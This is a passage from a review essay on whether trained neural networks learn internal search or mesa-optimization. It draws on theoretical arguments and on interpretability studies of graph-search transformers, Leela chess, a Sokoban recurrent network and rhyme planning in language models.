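u = 1 − max(0, x/2 + 1) + max(0, x/2 − 1).

Training may also be unable to reach a search algorithm even when one would perform best. Gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to improve the outputs a little. A new heuristic can help as soon as it is roughly right, but a search has to generate candidates, score them and pick the best, and any of these steps may be useless without the others. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem *reachability*. They expect it to be less severe in larger networks, because a wider range of possible algorithms offers more routes to a search.

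Saving intermediate results can make search more likely or reduce how much of it is needed. A network that passes information from one step to the next has more time to finish a long computation, which Hubinger and colleagues count in favour of search. But a system that has stored the best route between two cities doesn't have to search for it again when planning a longer journey that includes it. The more often such routes recur, the less the system has to search.

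### Does gradient descent select for search?

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that the description-length argument rests on a confusion between two ways of choosing programs. Human programmers look for short programs because their time is limited. The shortest sorting program is probably bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order and needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Gradient descent instead adjusts parameters to give the best approximate answers within a fixed computing budget.

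Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, or 5 billion operations in total. If scoring a candidate took 500 million operations, the network could compare only ten candidates. It could instead use all 5 billion operations to produce one answer, with a policy ten times as large as the scorer. Replacing the policy with a search for the policy would shorten the network's description, but the scarce resource is computation, not description length.

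He defines search as evaluating multiple candidates and returning the best, so his argument doesn't rule out training producing systems that pursue goals by control, as a thermostat does. He accepts that search may have the advantage where there are few regularities to exploit, such as in randomly generated mazes. He also thinks evolution is a poor guide to gradient descent, because a genome is far too small to specify a brain's connections one by one, so evolution had to favour compact designs.

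Several replies concern what counts as search. One commenter expected networks to learn both heuristics and a search that uses them. Vendrov agreed that this was possible, but said he would hardly call five steps of gradient descent from a very good starting point a search, because whatever supplied that point had already done most of the optimization. John Wentworth objected that a search is any process that accepts a wide range of problems and returns solutions, and that efficient searches evaluate few candidates. Under that definition, the computation needed to evaluate candidates is no longer a general objection to search. Wentworth added that a general search can call itself on parts of a problem, which makes it compact and useful, and that general ways of generating heuristics exist.

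Another commenter argued that training does favour short descriptions, because a simple behaviour leaves many parameters free to vary. More parameter settings therefore produce it, and gradient descent from a random start is more likely to end at one of them. Vendrov replied that gradient descent favours functions with a small norm, roughly those with small parameters, which is different from favouring short descriptions. In his example, the model is just a square matrix. Almost every random matrix has no description shorter than the matrix itself, so there is very little pressure towards the few that do. The commenter's argument holds only if many parameter settings produce the same behaviour, which is more plausible for a large network than for a matrix.

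Vendrov's argument makes it doubtful that training would select search merely because it is compact. It doesn't show that heuristics usually win, because that depends on how good each approach's answers are for the same amount of computation, which neither he nor his critics measured. A later essay, *Searching for Search*, acknowledges that very little is known about what kinds of algorithms we should expect networks to learn.

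### Memorizing and generalizing

Experiments on small networks can test whether more varied training leads to a general procedure, which is one part of the dispute. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers to continue random sequences in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). Each sequence came from one of K *Markov chains*, processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. Every chain had ten states and its own probabilities for moving between them.

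A network can predict these sequences in two ways. It can identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and use that chain's probabilities, stored in its parameters. Or it can search the sequence for earlier occurrences of the current state and count which states came next. Identifying the chain gives good predictions from a shorter sequence, but counting also works for chains that were not in the training data.

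The networks memorized the chains when there were fewer than about 94 and learned to count when there were more. The change was abrupt. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks, each from a different random starting point, on 94 chains. Some learned to count early, and others still hadn't after 50,000 steps.

To check that the first group of networks retrieved stored chains, the researchers took a network's internal summary of a sequence from one chain and inserted it while the network read a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities.

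The threshold depended on which method the network learned faster. Making the counting mechanism learn more slowly roughly doubled the number of chains needed before networks learned to count, although it didn't change what they could compute. Giving the network the identity of the chain it was reading, which makes memorizing easier, raised the threshold about tenfold. Whichever mechanism gets ahead early receives more of the later training, even if the other would eventually predict better. Hubinger and colleagues' formula doesn't account for this early advantage, because it assumes that training finds the best split.

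Networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains first learned to count, then gradually memorized the chains and lost the ability to handle new ones. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this memorization stops at about 7,000 chains, which have 630,000 independent probabilities in total (90 per chain). They extrapolated from how much longer the networks took to memorize as the number of chains rose. Their evidence suggests that the network can't reliably store and retrieve that many chains.

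Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same sequence of strategies in three other tasks, such as estimating the mixture of balls in an urn from a series of draws. They explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. After t steps of training, the log odds that a network memorizes are

γt^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC,

where ΔL is how much better memorizing predicts the training data and ΔC is how much more complex it is. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs, so ΔC grows with the number of tasks the network would have to store. The constants α and γ, and a third that adjusts the complexity term, come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

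Early in training, t is small and the simpler strategy dominates. The first term then grows until memorizing dominates instead. If α were 0.5, doubling the extra complexity would quadruple the time this takes. The fitted formula predicted the networks' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 on a task where the network had to infer a linear relation from examples. The formula covers only two strategies and only sequences from the training tasks.

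This supports the idea that training prefers short descriptions, but shows that the preference can be temporary. Larger networks also memorized more, as if they were penalized less for complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, whereas Gibson and colleagues expect the drift to stop above their second threshold. These views may be compatible, since Wurgaft and colleagues say the drift could take forever once both strategies make nearly the same predictions.

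More varied training produced a more general procedure in these experiments, as the task-diversity argument predicts. But that procedure was counting or a similar short calculation rather than search. These tasks all have a good general rule, so the experiments can't show what training produces when there isn't one.

### Learning to search a graph

There is no obvious short formula for finding a route through an unfamiliar graph of connected points. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers a list of one-way connections, a start and a goal, and trained them to output the next point on a route. The main models had six layers and handled graphs of up to 41 points. Each was trained on 883 million examples and tested on graphs that were not in its training data.

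The networks differed only in how the researchers generated their training graphs. In ordinary random graphs, the goal was usually so close that looking one or two steps ahead was enough. A network trained on these did badly when it had to look further, even at distances that sometimes occurred in training. The researchers designed another network's training graphs to require each look-ahead distance equally often and to make shortcuts useless. That network was nearly perfect on every type of graph they tested.

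Both networks were trained on an enormous variety of graphs, so the number of different situations can't explain why only one learned a general procedure. The outcome depended on whether simple heuristics were good enough. A count of situations is useful in Hubinger and colleagues' model only if it leaves out those that one heuristic can cover.

Saparov and colleagues also traced how the successful network worked. For each point in the graph, the network keeps a set of points reachable from it, and every layer merges these sets. If point 1 leads to 3 and point 3 leads to 5, the next layer records that 1 leads to 5. The distance covered can double at each layer, so five doublings reach 32 steps ahead. This is a run-time search because the network computes where the alternatives lead after it receives the graph, but it follows all the routes at once instead of one at a time. A fixed number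 of layers therefore limits search less than Controller A's step-by-step method suggests.

A network trained on distances of up to 12 steps also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't solve the problem. Letting the network write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but larger graphs remained difficult. The experiment supports Vendrov's exception for problems without shortcuts, but it also shows that gradient descent may fail to find a search procedure even when the network is large enough to carry it out.

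A regular graph can make search unnecessary. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers' accuracy at judging whether two points on a grid were connected approached 100% as the grid grew. Larger grids supplied more training pairs, and the networks could learn to compare the representations of the two points without tracing a path between them. The same approach failed on graphs made of separate chains, which supplied too few examples of connected points.

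### Mazes and repeated computation

Some recent networks avoid a fixed depth by running the same layers repeatedly. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) tests two such networks, each with 6.82 million parameters, on mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The training set had 1,000 mazes, each in eight versions made by rotation and reflection. An existing design, the Tiny Recursive Model, solved 94.5% of 1,000 new mazes at its best point in training. By the end of training, it had been trained on each version about 6,250 times, which gave it ample opportunity to memorize them.

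The success depended on consistent answers. Many mazes have several shortest routes, and the program that produced the training answers always broke ties in the same way. Earlier researchers had rotated the stored routes along with the mazes, so the answers no longer followed a single tie-breaking rule. Networks trained on those answers solved only 11.7% of the test mazes, compared with 84.6% for networks trained without rotated mazes. More varied data made the network worse because no single procedure could produce all the answers.

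These results don't show how much the repetition helped, because they include no network of the same size that runs its layers only once. The 94.5% is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the training checkpoint that scored best on the test mazes.

Developers can also hard-code the search and train only the objective. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this might reduce the pressure on a network to learn a search of its own. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) applies the approach to mazes of the same size. Training produces a function that scores every pattern of marked cells, and lower scores are better. A fixed search starts with all the open cells marked, changes one cell at a time whenever that lowers the score, and stops when no single change helps. In practice, it unmarks dead ends until only the route is left. With as few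 as 10 training mazes, the method solved at least 99 of 100 held-out mazes, although the researchers had used those same 100 to choose the training settings.

The learned objective wrongly gave an empty board a better score than the correct route in every maze the researchers checked during development. A more thorough search would therefore have returned the wrong answer. The simple search succeeded because it started from a full board and stopped when it reached the route.

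## Do game-playing networks search internally?

The transformers that learned to trace routes through graphs had a single artificial task, in which shortcuts didn't work. But a network could play chess or the puzzle game Sokoban well with heuristics, search or a mixture of the two. To find out which a network uses, researchers have examined its *activations*, the numbers each layer computes from an input.

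### What would count as evidence

Such studies can produce four different findings. A network may *represent* future moves, so that researchers can read them from its activations. It may *use* those representations, so that changing them changes its current move. It may *compare alternatives* by representing several continuations and selecting between them. Its answer may also *improve with more computation* on the same input. Look-ahead requires only the first two, whereas search also requires comparing alternatives.

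Researchers usually look for represented moves with a *probe*, a simple model that they train to predict something from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe gives each possible answer k the score

w_k · g,

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, and then picks the answer with the highest score. A probe might also work out the answer for itself. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on an untrained network or on the raw input, and see how much worse it does.

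A probe can predict a system's next action perfectly even if the system doesn't plan. When x is between −2 and 2, Controller B pushes −x/2 and moves the cart to x/2, so its next push will be −x/4. A linear probe can calculate that next push exactly from x, although B never calculates it in advance.

To test whether a network uses what a probe finds, researchers intervene on the activations. They may set some activations to zero (*ablation*), replace them with activations from a different input (*activation patching*), or add a probe's weights w_k to them to make the network represent answer k. The change has to be specific to the future move. Overwriting x in Controller B would change both the probe's prediction and B's present push, even though B doesn't use its next push to choose the present one.

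Improvement with more computation doesn't prove that a network is searching either. The single line of code based on Newton's method gets closer to 1/√x with every repetition, but it never compares two answers.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network without its usual tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that learned by copying the searches of an earlier version. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and scores a move from the final activations for the move's starting and ending squares. The researchers guessed that the network might also store future moves in the activations for the squares they involve.

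They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but that were difficult for a much smaller network. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting the moves of both players.

For each puzzle, the researchers changed one piece so that the original solution no longer worked, choosing a change that barely affected the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives that move.

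The square where the third move lands was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The square of the altered piece and the square where the first move lands also mattered, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, replacing the activations of even the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

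The researchers also found how some of this information travels. Transformers move information between positions through *attention heads*. Each of Leela's heads has 4,096 attention weights, one for every combination of a sending and a receiving square. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero.

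Other heads seem to compute what a future move would make possible. Each head's attention weights follow the moves of one type of piece. The researchers identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, for example, the rook heads can carry information from its landing square to the squares the rook would then attack. Blocking this flow lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose solutions continue past the third move.

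Finally, the researchers trained a probe that compares the activations of two squares at a time. Given the landing square of the first move, it found the landing square of the third with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on an untrained copy of Leela.

These results are good evidence that Leela represents and uses future moves in some positions, but the puzzles are far from typical. They are hard puzzles that Leela solves, and the opponent's reply is fairly predictable. In 83% of them, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. Most of the effects were weaker in the other puzzles, where the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares alternatives.

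### Planning or pattern matching?

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network and found that its look-ahead depends heavily on the type of position. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the third move lands elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. Two other heads matter more when all three moves land on one square, and no single head has a strong effect when they land on three different squares. The layer-12 head also plays a larger role in positions that lead to checkmate.

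Look-ahead sometimes extends beyond the third move. In a set of 2,200 longer puzzles, a probe predicted the landing square of the seventh move more accurately from the trained network than from an untrained one, though its accuracy was low. The layer-12 head also seems to carry information back from the fifth move. It responds to similar patterns of landing squares early and late in the sequence, which suggests a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance.

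Testing whether a network represents information doesn't establish whether it uses that information, so the two need separate tests. Probing Leela recovered information about where the opponent's moves (the second and fourth) land. But when those squares differed from the squares of the player's own moves, patching them had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice.

Cruz then tested whether Leela compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Altering the activations on the square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Leela's choice of first move therefore seems to depend on how both lines continue.

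This is weaker evidence of comparison than it may seem, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. Anything that makes one of the two moves less attractive therefore tends to raise the probability of the other. Two stored patterns, each supporting its own move, could produce the same result without the network comparing the moves before its final output.

Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For example, Leela might have learned that a sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4, and might store part of that pattern in its activations at h4. Altering those activations would then change its choice, even though it had never followed the line of play move by move. Leela uses similar mechanisms at several distances, which makes a long list of unrelated patterns less likely but doesn't rule out a flexible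 set of patterns.

Extra thinking time can't help settle the question either, because each decision takes exactly one pass through Leela's 15 layers.

### A Sokoban network that benefits from waiting

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push against a wall can make a level impossible to finish.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on levels with four boxes, with reward as the only training signal. They gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure. Its memory consists of grids that match the layout of the board. Three layers update these grids by applying the same small filters at every square, and the network runs all three layers three times before each action. It keeps the grids for the next step, so it can continue an unfinished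 computation.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. An earlier design with a built-in procedure for simulating the future solved 84% in the same tests.

Guez and colleagues also made trained networks wait for up to 10 steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, so the networks did more computation without getting new information. On harder levels, the success rate rose by about 5 percentage points.

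The researchers chose to judge planning by behaviour. They asked whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should be ruled out as a planner just because of how it works inside. Their results show that the network can use extra time, but not what it does with that time.

### Reading and changing the plan

Two groups then trained their own networks of this design and looked inside them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) described one with 1.29 million parameters in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) described another in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Both groups used probes to predict, for every square, which way the next box to leave it would go, or whether no box would leave it again. Together, the predictions form a map of arrows from boxes to targets.

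Taufeeque and colleagues' probe had an F1 score of 86.4% on difficult levels. F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that were right with the share of actual moves it predicted. The probe also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. In Bush and colleagues' study, a probe given only the activations for a single square did far better than one given the same part of the board itself.

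An ordinary network without memory also represents future moves. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one on the same game, and a probe on its activations scored 84.5%. This network works out its plan from scratch at every step, so extra time before it moves doesn't improve the plan. A network can therefore represent a plan without being able to improve it with more time.

To test whether their network uses its plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares along that route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They ran 200 levels in which the agent had to choose its own route and 200 in which it had to choose a route for a box.

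After interventions on the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the first set and pushed the box along it in 80.6% of the second. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% of the first set and 4.1% of the second. The gap was smaller in the first layer, where the box intervention succeeded 56.2% of the time and random changes 31.5%.

Taufeeque and colleagues used standard difficult levels instead. Their interventions redirected a box as intended 49.3% of the time. Some failures came from directing boxes into places where they would get stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the rate rose to 82.5%. After they stopped steering the network towards a bad plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

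The plans also change without interference. In one example from Bush and colleagues, the arrows first trace an attractive route that is blocked, then switch to a longer route that works. In another, the network changes which target it will push a box towards. Some arrows spread forward from boxes while others spread backward from targets, and several parts of a plan can grow at once. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they don't show how.

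### What happens during the extra time

The predicted plans become longer and more accurate while the network waits. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, six extra steps at the start raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. In many of the newly solved levels, an early mistake makes the level unsolvable. Without the extra time, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too soon and blocked the rest of the solution.

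The agent also gives itself extra time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles occur near the start of a level, when the plan is still poor. On hard levels, the probe's score averaged 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at similar times when the agent wasn't circling. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and 0.60 at other times.

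Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. In another experiment, the researchers trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The lower the penalty, the more often these versions stood still instead of circling, while the total steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant. Most of the circling therefore seems to be a learned way to compute for longer before an irreversible move.

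Bush and colleagues found that the network starts to benefit from waiting at about the same point in training that its plans become readable. They tested it after every million steps for the first 50 million, and the versions whose plans were more readable also gained more from waiting. This supports the idea that the network uses the extra time to plan, though two abilities can develop together without one causing the other.

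### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in the network from the 2024 study. The network's memory has 96 grids, called *channels*. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. In a "right" channel for boxes, for example, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will move right. Separate channels for the near and distant future let the network store two moves for the same square when different boxes will pass through it at different times.

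To test these labels, the researchers erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

The network starts path segments next to boxes, targets and the agent. Its filters then extend each segment one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. For example, if a square is active in the "right" channel, the forward filter activates the next square to its right. Other filters turn corners by passing activation to a channel for another direction. These filters are weaker, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

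Obstacles such as walls put negative values into the path channels. The same filters spread these values back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can develop. The network has therefore learned part of a model of the game, including where each push leads and which pushes are impossible, although nobody trained it to predict either.

When two directions compete for the same square, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains. On one level, for example, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, but one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

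This is much stronger evidence of comparison than the Leela experiments provide, because the competing routes and the mechanism that chooses between them are both visible. It also weighs against the 2024 study's low-confidence conclusion that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. That study found no values for competing plans, and the extra time a level required did not match the amount of work it took a standard search algorithm.

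Both results can be right if the network compares pieces of routes without scoring complete plans. This would help explain one failure from the 2024 study, in which the agent tried indefinitely to push two boxes onto the same target. Evaluating the complete plan should have revealed the conflict.

### Larger puzzles

The plan-building filters work the same way at every square, so they can run on a board of any size. But the part of the network that turns the plan into an action accepts only the 10-by-10 grids used in training (including the outer walls), so in the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next action from each square and combined the results.

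The modified network solved some larger puzzles from a public collection without any retraining.

| Size of level | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than in training | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

Size is only one reason for the decline, since the collection's levels also vary greatly in difficulty and many have more than four boxes. The number of boxes alone seems to matter little. Guez and colleagues' original network lost only 3.5 percentage points when they raised the number from four to seven on the usual grid.

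A simpler test isolated the effect of path length. The agent had to push boxes along a zigzag corridor with no difficult choices. It succeeded on every grid up to 15 by 15, extending paths well beyond its training size, but failed from 16 by 16 onward, however long it waited.

The later study suggests one reason: the learned strength of the path-extending filters was too low for such long routes. Multiplying it by 1.4 helped long paths remain active, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level. The procedure for extending a path therefore applies far beyond the training grid, although this was a single level and the network needed the adjustment to solve it.

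### Is there an explicit objective?

Measured against the four findings, the Sokoban network has the stronger case for internal search.

| | Leela's policy network | Recurrent Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Represents future moves | Yes, in selected puzzles | Yes |
| Uses them to act | Yes, but it depends on the position | Yes |
| Compares alternatives | Suggestive evidence | Yes, between competing path segments |
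| Improves with more computation | Can't be tested within one pass | Yes, up to a point |
| Has an explicit objective | None located | Disputed |

The strict definition of a mesa-optimizer requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective. It is still uncertain whether Leela searches. The network has a second output that estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing, but neither study shows that the network's choice of move depends on that estimate.

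Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the Sokoban network answers the question of whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They argue that its path channels serve as both a plan and a value function. Targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it, and the network follows the strongest path.

There is good evidence that the network searches, but weaker evidence that it has an explicit objective. Each step reduces the reward, so a function that scored complete routes should give longer ones a lower value. The path channels don't do this. The network usually prefers the shorter route only because that route connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The network also has small built-in biases toward some directions, which can decide a tie.

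The network has a separate output that predicts future reward, and a probe can recover this prediction almost perfectly from the activations of the whole board. But the prediction probably reflects a count of the squares the agent will visit, and the 2024 study found no sign that the network calculates a separate prediction for each competing plan.

So nobody has found a function in either network that scores candidates and that someone could edit to change the network's goal. The interventions that redirected the Sokoban agent changed its plan but left its standard for choosing plans the same. In this respect the Sokoban network resembles the shortened version of Controller A, which searches without containing its cost function. The Sokoban network would meet the looser condition that someone can work out the objective by inspecting the mechanism, because its filters visibly build routes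 from boxes to targets.

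## Do language models search, or recall?

The Sokoban network could improve its plan by waiting because its memory let it continue an unfinished computation at the next step. A language model produces each token with one forward pass through a fixed number of layers, then adds the token to its input and runs again. A search could therefore happen within a single pass, or across many passes with the text as its memory.

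Millidge argued in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that powerful search within a single forward pass would be hard to build. Search usually involves repeating steps and following branches, but a forward pass has a fixed length, can't run its layers again, and has no built-in way to branch. He treated search across passes separately because each token can carry information to later passes, as in a scratchpad.

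One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the range of possible feed-forward networks is too large to rule out one that optimizes directly. Another thought that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that they must do something close to search within a forward pass. A third answered that training at such a scale could instead give the models heuristics that produce the same behaviour.

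### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model can write the second line of a rhyming couplet word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it can pick the rhyme first and write a line that ends on it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports evidence of the second method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to a recognizable concept such as a word or a sound. They traced which features contributed to an output, then checked the explanation by changing those features in the original model.

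Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to restructure the line to suit "habit".

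The researchers then suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green" from another poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about boxes of books, for example, the model wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green."

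The model represents a future word and uses it to choose earlier ones, by the standards applied to the game-playing networks. Two candidate words are active at once, but the experiments don't show the model working out a line for each and comparing the two lines. The candidates seem to come from a stored association between sounds and words. So the model recalls a goal and writes towards it, which is planning but not necessarily search.

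Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their features missed some of the plans. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so their examples aren't a random sample of what the model does.

### How common is this kind of planning?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for that word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction, classifying it as improvisation when a feature affects the output only immediately before the future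 word appears.

Hanna and Ameisen first tested whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters plan one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Setting the features for the planned word to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where a model had failed to write it.

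Couplets showed much less planning. The researchers weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added features for a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes in the largest model. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the altered and original lines and had the altered model finish them. It was equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases, so the words leading up to the rhyme had done little to make it more likely. The features suggest that the model instead retrieves the sound it has to match from the end of the first line when it nears the end of the second.

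Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that planning is universal. They took couplets whose second lines the models had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the models fill in the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have made the rhyme at least somewhat more likely.

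They also changed the rhyme by altering activations on either the newline or the last word of the first line, whichever worked better. The last word is a poor place to test for a plan, because if a model attends to that word when it needs a rhyme, altering its activations will change the rhyme even if the model hadn't planned one.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separately tested the last word of a couplet's first line and the newline after it. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline. But replacing those activations with ones from a different couplet changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other two models kept using the last word of the first line. In Gemma, five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from that word to the newline.

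*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no plan at the newline in four smaller models. Injecting a feature for a word at the newline usually made that word the first of the new line and left the rhyme unchanged. In a separate test, replacing all the newline's activations with those from a matching poem had almost no effect on the rhyme.

| Study | Model | Is the rhyme readable at the newline? | Does changing the newline change the rhyme? |
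|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | In about half of poems | Yes, to the injected word in 70% of 25 poems |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes, in up to 63% of lines |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never |
| Jacopin | Four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters | Not found | In 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change |

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. Jacopin describes his result as a boundary condition for the Claude finding, not a refutation.

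### How far can one pass look ahead?

A rhyme requires the model to settle one fact about the future, whereas route-finding puzzles can require any number of steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central point. The model receives a list of the graph's connections and the end point of one branch, and must name the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike near the centre, so a model can beat random guessing only by following connections through the graph.

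They trained each model on branches of a single length, and the only feedback was whether its final answer was right. A small transformer with eight layers learned to handle branches three steps long. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which are much larger, handled five steps after further training. GPT-5.4 handled seven with its written reasoning switched off and some solved examples in the prompt. These figures are generous, because a model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than chance with any of the numbers of branches tested.

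The fine-tuned models solved graphs with ten short branches but failed on one with only 13 points, arranged in two branches of six steps, so they didn't fail because of the graph's size.

The trained models could follow longer routes than they could learn from directly. Language models trained on six, seven or eight steps guessed at random, but those trained on five steps did better than chance at all three longer lengths. On branches longer than those in its training, 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers were points on the correct branch, apparently because it traced the route back from the end and stopped too soon.

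These results fit Hubinger and colleagues' concern about reachability. On a six-step graph, a model that traces only part of the route may do no better than guessing, so training has little to reinforce. Saparov and colleagues avoided this problem by training one network on a mix of short and long distances, so that the network could learn to look a short way ahead and then extend that procedure.

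A fixed number of layers doesn't explain why these models stop at five or seven steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which points are connected in graphs up to 3^L steps across, so eight layers would cover 6,561 steps. They also found that a network learns this general method if its training graphs are within its capacity, but larger graphs lead it to learn a shortcut based on how many connections each point has.

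Millidge's conclusion therefore holds up better than his reason for it. Powerful search within a forward pass does seem hard to get, but mainly because training rarely finds it. The commenter who thought that feed-forward networks might contain direct optimizers was right that these networks can represent them.

### Arithmetic from small tables

Much of what a model does in a single pass looks like several pieces of recall combined. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two kinds of rule in parallel to add 36 and 59. One kind estimates the sum from the approximate sizes of the numbers and gives a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits and the stored fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

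This takes far less storage than memorizing whole sums, because there are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 but only 100 ordered pairs of last digits. The model also uses the same entry outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 becomes active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it seems to work out by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

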